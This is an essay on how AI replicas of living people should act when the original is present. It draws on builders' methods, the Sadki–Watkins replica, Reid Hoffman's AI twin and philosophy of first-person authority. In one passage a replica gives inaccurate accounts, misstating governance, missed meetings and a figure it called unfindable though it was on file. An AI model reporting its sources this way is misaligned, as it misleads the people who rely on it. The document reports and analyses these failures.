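# How an AI replica of a living person should behave when that person is present

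## What a replica of a living person is, and how it comes to meet that person

A replica is an AI system that answers, speaks or acts as one particular real person, called the original. Companies sell replicas as digital twins or AI clones, while philosophers tend to call them digital duplicates. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) applies that term to simulations of living, recently dead and historical people. It lists uses that include education, grief support, medical decision-making and continuing someone's creative work.

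Unlike a replica of a historical figure, a replica of a living person can meet its original, who may test it, sit beside it in a meeting, or come across it by accident. Both the person and the material used to build the replica are then sources on what the person thinks. Somebody has to decide whether the replica should defer to the person, argue, keep saying "I", accept corrections, or shut down.

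*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022), which predates the current products, described algorithms that learn from one person's data and simulate what that person would do in new situations. Its working examples included chess engines that play like a specific player. Such a model produces new behaviour and responds to whoever is dealing with it, whereas a deepfake video usually shows a fixed performance. The paper also separated four roles: the target (here, the original), the creator who builds the model, the operator who runs it, and the interactor who deals with it. One person may fill several of these roles, and much of the difficulty about presence arises when the original is in a role the builder had not planned for them to fill.

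The names for these systems imply different degrees of likeness to the person. Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen (2026), in *From AI SIM to AI Twinning*, place the systems on a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication, and the ones described below are nearer the imitation end. Methuku and Myakala (2025), in *Digital Doppelgangers*, distinguish clones of living people from "generative ghosts", which imitate the dead, though they add that a clone may keep running after the person dies.

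### How builders make a replica

Nearly all current replicas start from a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. The model may have learned a lot about a famous author but nothing about a private person, so the builder has to add information about the person being replicated. Builders usually do this by giving the model instructions, having it search through documents, or training it further.

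The simplest way to make a replica is to begin the conversation with an instruction telling the model to play the person. The model then relies on its training for everything else. Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, tested how this affects accuracy, using one AI agent, four public experts and 20 questions about obscure positions that those experts had documented. When the agent had no role to play, it declined to answer if it lacked the answer, and it never attributed a wrong position to an expert. With a one-line instruction to be the expert, it named a wrong position in one to three answers. With a longer profile that the model had written from memory, it did so in three or four. Kassis notes that the counts are too small to be significant alone, but all four AI graders recorded the same pattern. Telling a model to be someone seems to make it less likely to admit that it does not know what that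 person thinks.

Builders can put much more than one line into the instructions. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) mentions one research team that pasted in two hours of interview transcript per person, and another that used answers to a 500-question survey. A newer practice, common in workplaces, is called "distilling" a person into a skill. As *CounterPersona* (2026) explains, this means extracting workflows, rules and habits into reusable files. The term is misleading because the model does not change, whereas distilling in machine learning normally means training one model on another's behaviour.

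*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process from end to end. A user names the colleague and provides material such as Slack or WeChat logs, email archives, PDFs and screenshots. The software sorts this into a local folder, and a language model reads it twice. One pass extracts how the colleague works (standards, review criteria, rules of thumb) and the other extracts the colleague's manner (tone, ways of pushing back, limits). Each pass produces an editable text file, and a third file combines the two for an AI agent to load. When the user objects that "he would not say that", the software records the scene, the wrong response and the right one, archives the old version and generates a new one. The person who makes the correction need not be the colleague, and the project began with colleagues who had left.

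A file stays as it was when it was generated. With retrieval, the system searches the person's documents when a question arrives, then passes what it finds to the model along with the question. Wellyanto and colleagues built their replica of one of the paper's authors this way, combining instructions with retrieval from ten years of that author's messages. In Kassis's test, a plain keyword search over an expert's published material answered 15 to 17 of the 20 obscure questions, against at most 10 for a model working from memory. A compiled file answered all 20, but Kassis had drawn the questions from the same material as the file, so that score was close to guaranteed. He also warns that a file may keep presenting a view its subject gave up long ago, or turn a qualified statement into a general rule.

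The third way is fine-tuning, which changes the model itself by continuing its training on the person's own words. This mostly improves the replica's voice. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), trained writers and language models imitated 50 well-known authors, and expert judges compared the results blind. When the model had only instructions and examples, the judges preferred the human imitation in 82.7% of cases. After the model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, they preferred its imitation in 62%. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, 2026) used more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages and found that fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better, while retrieval and memory-based methods did better on personal opinions and preferences.

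Fine-tuning is also not a good way to keep a replica current. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on facts it had already learned peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new ones. Accuracy did not fall when the training data excluded the new facts.

Any of these replicas can also have a voice or a face. *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Meta's replica of its chief executive learns from his mannerisms and tone as well as from his public statements and recent thinking on strategy. A synthetic voice makes a replica's statements sound familiar to the person's colleagues, whether or not the statements are right, but it gives the system no more information about the person.

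How current a replica is therefore depends on the method used to build it. A bare instruction adds nothing from after the end of the model's training. Fine-tuning adds the person's words up to the day the builder collected them, and a skill file is current only to its last revision. Retrieval can supply information that is only minutes old, if somebody has saved the relevant document and the system opens it. None of these methods can capture a decision that the original made this morning and has told nobody about.

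### Four situations of presence

Here, the person being replicated is "present" if they are taking part in the conversation or if someone could ask them something right away. The system may have no sign that they are present. Four situations differ enough to need separate treatment.

In the simplest case, the original talks to the replica alone. Zuckerberg was doing this in April 2026, training and testing his own AI character before employees were to use it. The original is there as a tester, there is no confusion about who is who, and a wrong answer misleads nobody else.

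It is harder when the person and the replica both appear before other people. Wellyanto and colleagues made a game of this, in which a friend or colleague of the author chatted by text with two unnamed participants, the author and the replica, and had to say which was the real one. The game sets a topic, such as how to save a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that friends cannot simply quiz each other on shared memories. The friends picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds, but 20 rounds are too few to show that they did better than guessing. The replica's task was to pass for the original while the original tried to be recognised. Few workplaces would ask for that, but their staff may have some milder difficulty telling the two apart.

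The original may also use the replica without being identified. In March 2026 the technology journalist Casey Newton learned that Grammarly, a writing assistant, was offering AI-generated editing advice under his name and those of many other writers, without having asked him. *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* describes how Newton signed up for a free trial and pasted in one of his own drafts to look for his replica. The software offered him advice under the names of other journalists and critics, but never under his. If it had, the replica would have been advising Newton himself, with only a trial account and a draft to indicate who he was.

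Finally, the original may be within reach but take no part in the exchange, because they cannot speak or because nobody asks them. The most serious case is a patient who is in the room but unable to speak. ARY News' *Mark Zuckerberg creates AI clone of himself to interact with Meta staff* (2026) reports that Uber staff built a "Dara AI" to rehearse presentations before giving them to their chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. The rehearsal is useful because Khosrowshahi will give his own verdict later. That check may be missing at a gaming media company in Shandong, described in Hou's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (2026), where a model of an employee's working habits and conversations remained after he resigned. It greeted his former colleagues as his "digital avatar" and invited questions at any time.

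### A board president and her copy

*Be careful, Karen*, an August 2026 account by Reda Sadki, describes a single evening in which most of these difficulties arose. Sadki works at a foundation whose board president, Karen Watkins, is a scholar of how adults learn at work and has been his mentor since 2016. He says he built a replica of her in three hours, using tools anyone can download, while chatting with Watkins herself. He built it from private calls, board minutes, correspondence and messages. The replica was an agent that, before answering, searched the foundation's records, opened files and decided how much searching the question needed.

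Its first answer contained four false statements. It described part of the foundation's governance backwards, giving one role an authority it does not have. It said that a meeting had not taken place when it had. It misread an arrangement that it had seen only from outside. It also said that a figure could not be found anywhere, although the foundation had recorded it weeks earlier. The answer also opened with regret for six months of silence between Sadki and Watkins, who had spoken nine hours before.

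Sadki found the cause in ten minutes. The agent had searched his working notes, a task tracker and a few strategy documents, but had never opened the folder of processed meeting records, which contained the answers to three of the six questions the agent had set itself. He attributes every wrong answer to this omission, including another error, a claim that a document still awaited Watkins's signature four weeks after the signing. He later traces that error to a wrong row in a list of commitments. The two explanations are compatible, since checking the meeting records might have exposed the wrong row, but a replica can evidently go wrong both by missing a good source and by trusting a poor one.

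He then ran ten fixed test questions, each in a fresh session, and marked the answers on a scorecard of 31 observable behaviours drawn from a study of how Watkins works. The replica failed the question on accountability. It raised no outstanding commitments because every row in the list was flagged as unchecked, and a separate rule barred it from stating unchecked claims as fact. Sadki checked the rows, corrected two, and ran the question again with the same model and code. The score for listening rose from 0.42 to 0.72 and the score for accountability from 0.53 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means that every behaviour was present.

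These figures warrant some caution because Sadki built the replica, wrote the questions and the scorecard, and did the scoring. The before-and-after comparison also uses only one question, and a language model's answers vary from run to run even when nothing else changes. The diagnosis is more persuasive than the figures because anyone with access to the files could check it.

In one of the ten questions, meant as a trap, Sadki asked the replica for an email to the rest of the board, in Watkins's voice and with her sign-off, saying that she had reviewed a proposal and supported it. He wrote that she was travelling and would approve anyway. The replica refused, still in her voice, explaining that the email would put his position under her name and the board would be reading an approval she had not given. It then suggested what he could send as himself and what Watkins would need to reply quickly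 while travelling.

It was less careful about Sadki's own affairs. When he asked how he might handle partners better, it told him, "You lead with the gift. You never name the price," and cited several partnerships as evidence. Sadki addressed it as Karen and told it to be careful. He said it had misread every one of those partnerships because it had inferred his intentions from a tracker that lists only what people signed.

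While Sadki was still building the replica, he and the real Watkins both chatted with it in one Slack channel. He says only that it was weird to have the two of them there. He also says he has not yet obtained her consent in the way he thinks proper, which would mean showing her the replica and its sources, asking her, and giving her a single instruction that deletes it. Until then, the replica tells anyone who meets it that it is provisional and that she has not approved it.

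Suppose the replica writes in that channel that a document awaits Watkins's signature, and she replies that she signed it a month ago. Under Sadki's rules, a correction becomes permanent only after it has come up in two separate sessions, and he states no exception for Watkins. A designer has to decide whether her word should count at once, and whether it should count for as much on a date in the minutes as on what she believes.

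The list of commitments includes overdue items of Watkins's own, but the replica never raised one across all ten test questions. If it correctly raised one in front of her and she remembered the matter differently, should it hold to the record or drop the point? The replica would not sign an email to the board as Watkins, yet it spoke to Sadki in the first person as Watkins all evening. A first-person apology means something different in a channel where Watkins is also typing. She knew of the replica and had talked to it, but does that amount to consent? If she told it in the channel to stop, would it have to?

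## The view that the replica should give way to the person

The view that Watkins's replica should give way to her starts from the fact that she could settle most of these questions by typing a single line. People consult a replica because the person it copies is busy, asleep or travelling. Once Watkins is in the channel, her colleagues can ask her and no longer need a prediction of her answer. Two recent proposals also assume that the person is absent. *From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) describes a "twin agent" that operates only where the person is absent. *Habermolt* (2026) describes public deliberation in which an agent acts for someone who is away, and that person can later inspect and correct what it said.

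This argument weakens as replicas improve, and colleagues might have no reason to prefer Watkins to a replica that always predicted her answer correctly. The stronger argument is that even a perfect predictor could not take her place, because a person who says "I support this" is often doing more than reporting on herself.

### Why a person's word about their own mind carries extra weight

If Watkins says she believes a plan will fail, her colleagues normally assume that she does believe it. They would be less ready to assume so if one of them said it about her. Philosophers call this special standing first-person authority. In the essay collection *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) says it covers what someone believes, wants or intends now. People normally make such claims without evidence, and other people's evidence sometimes shows that they are wrong. Even then,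 Davidson holds, they keep a special claim to be right about their own attitudes. By contrast, people stop relying on an eyewitness who proves unreliable.

Davidson's explanation begins with a man who says "Wagner died happy." Suppose he and his listener both know that he holds this sentence to be true. If he also knows what he means by it, he knows what he believes. His listener may not, because she has to work out his meaning from his other words, his actions and his surroundings. He can occasionally be wrong about his own meaning, but she has only his pattern of speech and behaviour to go on, so it makes no sense for her to suppose that he usually misunderstands himself. Davidson concludes that nobody can interpret a speaker without presuming that the speaker generally knows what he means.

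A replica is in the listener's position. It works from what Watkins has said and written, as a colleague would, and when it says "I think the plan will fail," it is still making a claim about somebody else. Quoting her exactly does not change this. *Davidson on Self-Knowledge*, a commentary on these essays, points out that someone who knows no Spanish can truly say "I mean está lloviendo by 'Está lloviendo'" without knowing what the sentence means. A replica can likewise repeat one of Watkins's sentences word for word without settling what she meant by it.

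Davidson explains why people are usually right about their own minds, and the philosopher Richard Moran adds that they also make up their minds. Moran's *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004) distinguishes theoretical questions, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", which a person answers by discovering something already there, from deliberative questions, such as "What am I going to do now?", which a person answers by making a decision. Questions about belief can also be deliberative. If Watkins were asked whether she believes a proposal is sound, she would normally examine the proposal rather than herself, and her conclusion would settle what she believes. Her replica would search her correspondence. Both might answer "yes", but only Watkins would have decided anything, and if she had only just decided, her earlier messages could not contain the decision.

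A thought experiment shows that this point doesn't depend on accuracy. In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, McGeer borrows from Moran the case of a woman who has complete and perfectly reliable information about her own mind but cannot affect what happens in it. She would know herself only as a telepath might know her, and something would be badly wrong with her as an agent. A perfect replica would know the person in the same way the telepath does. McGeer concludes that we owe people deference about their own minds to the extent that we treat them as responsible agents, and that they take on obligations in return. Someone who says what she thinks has to act accordingly, or else retract, explain or apologise. If Watkins tells the board that she supports a proposal and then votes against it, the board can ask her why, but if only her replica said so, the board can complain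 only that the prediction was wrong.

Much the same is true of telling people things. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran argues that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the listener a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. A reviewer of his book *The Exchange of Words* gives the example of a man who walks to the fridge, obviously to get another beer. His walk is evidence that there is beer in the fridge, but he has not given anyone his word that there is. The reviewer doubts that the contrast is so sharp, since a person's word may be a distinctive kind of evidence. Even if the reviewer is right, the case for giving way still holds, provided that a replica cannot supply that kind of evidence.

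People can authorise others to make commitments for them. A manager may let an assistant accept meetings, and could let a replica do the same. The commitment then comes from the authorisation, regardless of how well the assistant or replica can predict the manager. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns of an "authorization gap", in which a replica stays within a broad permission but does something the person would not have endorsed in that setting. If the person is present, the replica can ask her instead of guessing.

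### The interest in being the author of one's own acts

These arguments explain why a replica's word should count for less than the original person's, but they do not show that the replica wrongs that person by speaking. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) argues for that stronger claim from people's interest in being the sole origin of the actions and performances that others attribute to them.

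Kirkpatrick imagines that A owes B £50 and intends to pay. Before A can write a cheque, B steals the chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. B had a right to the money but has still wronged A, because the payment was A's to authorise. Kirkpatrick argues that a deepfake can wrong its subject in the same way even when everything it depicts is accurate. The subject's consent removes the wrong, but labelling the deepfake does not, just as admitting to a forgery does not make it permissible.

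The email that Sadki requested as a trap is similar to the forged cheque, because the approval would not have been Watkins's, even if he was right about what she would decide.

The argument applies only loosely to most replicas. Kirkpatrick writes about what he calls biometric identity, chiefly the face and voice, which a text-only replica does not use. And someone who commissioned her own replica has little reason to object to its existence. But his point that consent has limits still applies. In another of his examples, a film actor who agreed to perform a scene has not agreed to a generated duplicate of it. By the same reasoning, an employee who lets a replica answer questions during her holiday has not agreed to have it answer beside her in a meeting.

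*Cognitive Digital Twins* warns that colleagues may read a close imitation's output as the person's own endorsement. They have more reason to do so if she is in the room and says nothing, so she must either interrupt her replica or let its answer pass as hers.

### What giving way involves

*Cognitive Digital Twins* uses an invented worker, Maya, whose replica sends messages and accepts meetings for her. Suppose her colleague Daniel asks the replica, in the team's channel, whether to keep a product launch in June. "Maya would keep June," it says. "She sees nothing to gain from waiting." Maya, who has just joined the channel, writes, "I thought so in April, but I've changed my mind. The testing isn't finished and I want September." The replica replies, "Maya is here, so I'll stop answering for her. I relied on her planning note of 14 April, and I've marked my answer as out of date. Priya got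 the same answer on Monday, so I'm sending her this correction." When Daniel then asks what would make Maya choose June again, the replica posts nothing and Maya answers him.

The replica might well have predicted what she would say to Daniel, but posting the prediction first would change her task. She would be checking whether the replica had got her right instead of thinking about the launch, and if it had not, she would have to contradict it in front of her team. In Moran's terms, this would turn a deliberative question into a theoretical one.

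Maya's correction takes effect at once. Under Sadki's two-session rule, the replica could recommend June again the next morning. The rule is a sensible guard against a third party's careless remark, but it would have the replica treat Maya's own statement of what she now wants as just more evidence to be confirmed.

The old answer stays visible, with a label. It was a fair account of Maya's view in April, and Priya may have booked a venue because of it. If the replica deleted the answer, Priya could not show why she made the booking. She also needs to hear about the change. *Cognitive Digital Twins* describes a "source gap", in which recipients may not know whether something came from the person, the replica, or someone using the replica's help. If Priya thought Monday's answer came from Maya herself, she has no particular reason to check it again. The system therefore has to log each answer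 and who received it at the time it gives the answer.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) provides a model for the handover in its description of a "delegate", a copy that starts with only as much of the original's information as one task requires, runs for a single finite session, and ends by producing a report of limited length. The original reads this report as she would read anything else, and the delegate's session is not merged back into her. A report to Maya might list what the replica told people on her behalf, what it accepted, and which questions are still open, so that she could decide what to stand by.

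On this view, the replica gives way by default, but the person may tell it to carry on. Zuckerberg, for example, could not have tested his own AI character if it had fallen silent whenever he appeared.

### When people are wrong about themselves

Deferring to the person looks less wise if people are poor judges of their own opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey on moral principles and current controversies, then used a magic trick to show them the reverse of two answers they had just given. The participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of their original position. A replica with access to the unaltered survey could have reported their answers more accurately than they did.

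Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the same trick with political statements in Argentina. Participants were less confident about the altered answers even when they had not noticed the change. Unlike in Sweden, their voting intentions did not change. They seem to have kept some trace of their original opinions.

These experiments most directly test whether people recognise their own earlier answers, which is a matter of memory. But they also raise a doubt about present attitudes, since someone who will defend either side of a question within minutes may have no settled view. Moran's account allows for this. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran (2004) describes the capacity behind first-person authority as "partial, fragile, and imperfect". He accepts that most beliefs form without deliberation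 and claims only that people can sometimes settle what they believe by weighing reasons. If a person has no settled view, a replica is not obviously better placed to say what she thinks, because her old answers do not record a settled view either.

Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, distinguishes three kinds of authority a claim can have: epistemic (it is the best evidence others have), ethical (others ought to accept it out of respect) and metaphysical (making the claim makes it true). She argues that people have all three over their gender, though none is absolute. If the distinction applies to Maya, the experiments mainly weaken her epistemic authority. Her colleagues still owe her the respect due to someone who can make up her own mind, and when she says "I want September" as a decision, saying so does much to make it true. They may still point out that her actions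 suggest otherwise. McGeer regards such challenges as compatible with first-person authority. The opposing view addresses whether a replica should make them.

### Rewriting the record

More troublingly, people could use a replica's deference to falsify their own past. A chief executive who publicly backed a merger that failed might later tell his replica that he had opposed it all along. If the replica accepts this, every employee who asks it about the merger will hear the false account in his voice.

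He need not be lying. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* compared American voters' predictions before an election with their memories of those predictions a week after it. Harris voters remembered being more optimistic about the result than they had been, while Trump voters remembered being more pessimistic. Both false memories fitted how the voters probably felt about the result.

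The best reply comes from Davidson, who restricts first-person authority to the present tense. The replica should accept Maya's "I want September" because it is about her mind now, but "I've always wanted September" is partly about April, and her April note counts against it. Watkins's word likewise settles whether she supports a proposal today, but the replica should check the signed copy to establish whether she signed a document last month. Her memory is still good evidence, and the replica should at least recheck its sources when they conflict with it, because they can be wrong, as Sadki's list was.

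The interest in authorship does not help the executive either, because it protects people from having acts they never performed attributed to them, and he did back the merger. Kirkpatrick adds that people have no authority to stop others from referring to their public appearances. The executive can still say he was wrong, but a retraction makes sense only if the original statement still exists, which is another reason for the replica to keep old answers and mark them as superseded.

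Some statements are hard to classify as being about the present or the past. If Maya says "I never meant that as a promise", she is talking about a past intention that may not appear in any document. She has better access to it than her colleagues do, but she may also have a motive to misremember it. On Davidson's account, what her words meant also depends partly on the clues she gave her listeners. The replica can do little more than keep her original words and her later explanation together.

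If Maya did promise Priya a June launch, changing her mind does not cancel the promise. As Kirkpatrick notes, a promise binds until the person who received it releases the one who made it. The replica can mark Maya's preference for June as superseded, but not her promise. Her authority also depends on her being able to make up her mind, so patients who have lost that capacity need to be considered separately.

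Statements about the future cause trouble even when the person is sincere and well. When Maya says "I'll finish the testing by Friday", she expresses both an intention and a forecast, and she has authority only on the intention. If she has missed the last four Fridays, the replica may have the better forecast. If the replica simply gives way, her colleagues will plan around a date that its files give good reason to doubt.

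## The view that the replica should challenge the person

Maya has missed four Fridays in a row, and her replica may be the only thing in the channel that has kept track. People who think replicas should challenge the person believe it should tell her. Colleagues who consult the replica while she is away want it to agree with her, because they are using it to find out what she thinks. Maya already knows what she thinks, so an answer that matches hers gives her little beyond reassurance. They argue that she learns most when the replica disagrees with her and has a good point.

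A colleague could also challenge Maya and would probably understand more of the situation, but colleagues may not want to contradict someone who decides their pay, and few have read ten years of her messages. The replica can also argue from her own premises. If a consultant tells Maya that she is taking too big a risk, she can reply that the consultant is more cautious than she is. She can't easily give that reply when the replica cites a standard she wrote and applied to Daniel's project last year.

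Solomon's paradox is psychologists' name for people's tendency to give wiser advice to others than to themselves. Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to an AI Mirror*, used this idea to build a chatbot that recorded how people advised a friend and then offered them the same kind of advice. On this argument, the replica only has to remind Maya of judgement she already has and isn't using, so it doesn't need to be a better judge of her life than she is.

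The replica can object and still let the person answer and decide, so she keeps her first-person authority. She may also have asked for the objection in advance. A manager who tells her replica in January to remind her of her hiring rules has authorised it to interrupt her in June, when she is about to break them. Some people seem to want this. In *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being*, Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues (2026) interviewed prospective users of self-clones, chatbots that copy the person using them. One hoped that a clone would "hold me accountable" for unethical actions.

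### Hoffman interviews Reid AI

In April 2024, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman made an early public attempt at this when he released a 14-minute video of himself talking to Reid AI, an AI version of himself. A custom chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 produced its answers, drawing on 20 years of his books, speeches, articles and podcasts. Hour One generated the moving image, and ElevenLabs cloned the voice. *Tech billionaire hosts AI interview with himself* reports that Hoffman had not originally wanted a digital twin. In *Reid Hoffman meets his AI twin*, he explains that he made the recording to see how it "might challenge me in new ways". Christian reproduces a fuller version of his description on an education blog, in which Hoffman adds that he wanted to know how closely its responses "match—and test—my thinking". Those aims are in tension, since a twin that matched his thinking perfectly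 would seldom test it.

In the first half, Hoffman asked the questions. According to Popular Science's *Watch a tech billionaire talk to his AI-generated clone*, he had Reid AI summarise his book *Blitzscaling* for the smartest person in the world, for five-year-olds, for *Seinfeld* fans and for Klingons. When he asked how to improve his LinkedIn page, it suggested "personal flair", such as a colourful header image. In the press accounts, it came closest to contradicting him when he asked which of them would make the better video host. It pointed to its strengths with large amounts of data, frequent updates and several languages, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Reid Hoffman Creates a DeepFake of Himself, Reid AI*.

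Then Reid AI questioned Hoffman about regulation, ethics and jobs. GeekWire, a technology news site, was most interested in his answer about Inflection AI, which he had co-founded and whose chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, had just left for Microsoft. Hoffman said that Suleyman wanted to build a large-scale consumer product, which would have taken years to become a business, but that the real opportunity for a start-up was selling to developers. The answer was useful, but any interviewer could have got it by asking the same question.

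Much of the coverage was about how lifelike the twin was. New Atlas' *Reid Hoffman's AI clone* praised the audible breaths between sentences, and noted that the twin appeared to wipe its nose and smear the result on the table and that there was a jump cut every time it began to speak. In a hostile article, Popular Science's writer found the advice bland and complained that Hoffman brushed aside concerns about bias, privacy, jobs and ownership. When a LinkedIn user asked Hoffman how to reduce the risk of impersonation, he replied with a link to a clip of Reid AI answering.

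Popular Science also complained that Reid AI understands nothing, so it isn't thinking anything when it says "I think that's a great point." But a replica can challenge someone without understanding anything, just as a bank statement can prove someone wrong about their spending. Reid AI's blandness is more damaging to the view, and so is the editing of the video, which makes it poor evidence of how often the replica challenged Hoffman.

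Hoffman later discussed the video with the investor Joanna Rees, in a conversation that the entrepreneurs' network Endeavor published. He compared the experience to watching videos of yourself. He said that a twin that told you what you should most improve would be "an interesting experiment", which suggests that his had not done so. He also said that as a writer he constantly puts his drafts into several ordinary models and asks them to argue against him, and that he sometimes finds he has underplayed a counterargument.

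Hoffman got his most useful challenges from systems that were not imitating him, which is a problem for the view that replicas should challenge the person. If a general model can supply counterarguments to a draft, a replica has to offer something else, and for that it has the record of one person's words and decisions.

### Four kinds of contradiction

A replica can use that record to contradict its original about a fact, a view she used to hold, what she will do next, or what sort of person she is. These contradictions require very different amounts of evidence.

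Suppose Maya tells the finance team that she approved £40,000 for testing, but her replica has a form with her signature approving £60,000. The replica should speak up in the channel, because finance is about to act on the wrong figure. It could say, "The form you signed on 3 May says £60,000. Is there a later one?" Maya can check this by opening the form, which justifies the interruption. The question allows for a later form that the replica doesn't have. Failing to find any approval would be a much weaker reason to contradict her. Sadki's replica, for example, said that a figure could not be found when it was on file.

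The model's general training does not give it good enough grounds to dispute the person's account of their own work either. Hoffman told Rees that he once asked a model whether he had created a knock-off of the board game *Settlers of Catan*, and it answered that he had made *Secret Hitler*. In fact he had made *Trumped Up Cards*, a take on *Cards Against Humanity*. He worked out that the model had probably confused his game with *Secret Hitler* because the makers of *Cards Against Humanity* also made *Secret Hitler*.

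**A replica could argue for a view the person used to hold.** In October 2024 Hoffman released a second video, in which an AI version of his 2004 self pitched LinkedIn to him. In *Reid Hoffman pitches LinkedIn to himself*, Hoffman (2024) describes the AI as trained to think as he did when LinkedIn was a start-up. A past self might recover reasons that the person has since forgotten, but it is hard to build an accurate one. A language model trained in the 2020s has read what became of LinkedIn, and may argue with a confidence that nobody could have had in 2004. A past self built from what someone remembers today will also repeat the distortions in their memory. A clinician in the interview study by Shirvani and colleagues said that "our understanding of past selves is quite skewed". Documents from the time are a safer source. The artist Michelle Huang gave GPT-3 her childhood journals and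 talked to the result, which she found unexpectedly healing.

Suppose Maya wrote in April that she wanted to launch in June because her two largest customers decide in July whether to renew. The replica should accept the change to September, but it can still ask, "In April you were worried about the July renewals. What happens to them now?" Her old reason may still matter if nothing has resolved it. If she says both customers have already renewed, the replica should record that and stop asking. Another of the therapists worried that a clone would carry on "as if it's day one" while the client changed, as the replica would if it brought up June every week.

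When a replica contradicts the original about what she will do, it should base its prediction on her past behaviour in similar situations. Before GPT-4's release, Reid Hoffman asked it how Reid Hoffman would make money by investing in artificial intelligence. It recommended identifying the largest market, working out what the technology could replace, and then recruiting a team. Hoffman said most business school professors would give this answer, and called it "completely wrong" about how venture investors work. GPT-4 was not a replica and had no special material on him, but a replica can fail in the same way when its record doesn't cover a situation and the model fills the gap with what a typical person in that job would do.

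Suppose Maya announces that she will answer every customer complaint herself during launch week. In four of her last five launches, she handed the complaints to someone else by the third day. That is 80%, but Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples like this one, adds one imaginary case of each outcome and gives (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 71%. This is reason enough for the replica to ask who will take over if she gets too busy, but not to reassign the work without asking her. The replica should also list the launches it counted, since Maya may remember that she was ill during two of them.

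Telling her the prediction may change what happens. She might be annoyed enough to answer every complaint, which would make the forecast wrong but useful as a warning. Or she might give up sooner because even her replica predicted she would. To find out whether the forecasts were any good, a builder would have to log some of them without showing her, then compare them with her own forecasts.

Maya asks her replica in private what she does badly as a manager. Over the past year she and Daniel have disagreed in writing 14 times, and 11 times she accepted his plan within a day. She may avoid conflict, but Daniel may also have been right, or they may have continued the argument by phone, which no file records. Judging her character on this point also depends on how much conflict a manager ought to have, which the messages don't show. The replica can reasonably give her the count and the possible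 explanations, because she asked and can check them. It has no good reason to volunteer the judgement that she avoids conflict, especially in front of Daniel.

Much of what a record contains about a person's character is her own opinion of herself, which may be unfair. One of the therapists gave the example of someone who calls themselves a narcissist because a partner said so. A replica that found this in an old message could repeat it years later as an insight. Another therapist objected to a perfect copy because "you clone all of the insecurities." A harsh replica could seem perceptive simply because it told the person what she already feared. If Maya wants to know whether she avoids conflict, she would do better to ask Daniel.

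### Experiments with self-clones

Experiments on people talking to copies of themselves have mostly tested encouragement. In *Talking to an AI Mirror*, 180 adults with mild mental health concerns first spent about nine minutes advising an invented friend who had imposter syndrome. They then talked to one of three chatbots, with 60 people in each group. The first chatbot played a counsellor called Sam, the second copied the participant's writing style, and the third copied both that style and how the participant had supported the friend. The second and third posed as the participant's future self, who had come through the present difficulty. The main measure was a questionnaire on emotional and cognitive engagement, roughly how involved people felt and whether they thought the chatbot suited their goals.

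Shirvani and colleagues say in their abstract that the clones produced significantly higher engagement. Across all participants, though, the clones averaged slightly lower than Sam (22.44 against 23.35), and the difference was not significant. The clones did better only when the analysis left out the 56 people who found their clone unconvincing. The other 64 averaged 25.03 with the clone that copied their writing and 25.34 with the one that also copied their support. This difference from Sam was statistically significant (F(2, 121) = 4.366, p = .015) and amounts to about 7% of the variation in scores. The reported averages imply that the unconvinced participants scored only about 19.3, well below Sam's average.

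That comparison can't establish that clones are more engaging. Participants rated their clone's believability after the conversation, so people who had enjoyed it may have been more inclined to call it believable. The analysis also kept everyone in Sam's group, including anyone who found Sam unconvincing. A safer reading is that users are divided over self-clones. Ten weeks later, 66 of the 120 people who had talked to a clone did so again, and their average engagement score barely changed, from 21.98 to 21.74. Novelty therefore probably doesn't explain the scores, though people who disliked their clone may have been less willing to return.

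One unconvinced participant said that if the clone didn't know about experiences they had had, "it's obviously not me". Others doubted the clone because it was too wise or too kind. Maya is likewise likely to stop listening to a replica that contradicts her when it plainly doesn't know about something important in her life.

In *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) assigned 92 people to talk for seven minutes with either a neutral voice chatbot or an AI version of their older self, presented as text, voice or a moving avatar. Compared with the neutral chatbot, all three versions of the future self increased people's hope, motivation and sense of connection to their future. The avatar had the largest effect on how vividly people imagined that future (an adjusted effect of 1.08, against 0.88 for voice and 0.86 for text), but the formats did not differ significantly.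 People who found the conversation more persuasive tended to gain more in connection (r = 0.39, about 15% of the variation). Since the comparison was with a neutral chatbot, the gains might have come from discussing one's own life with any well-informed system, whoever it pretended to be.

People may feel closer to their future self without accepting criticism from it. Still, some older research suggests that encountering a future self can change what people do. Albrecht and colleagues cite a finding that bank customers who saw an aged image of themselves were 16% more likely to contribute to a retirement account. The image challenged them mildly by drawing attention to interests they were neglecting.

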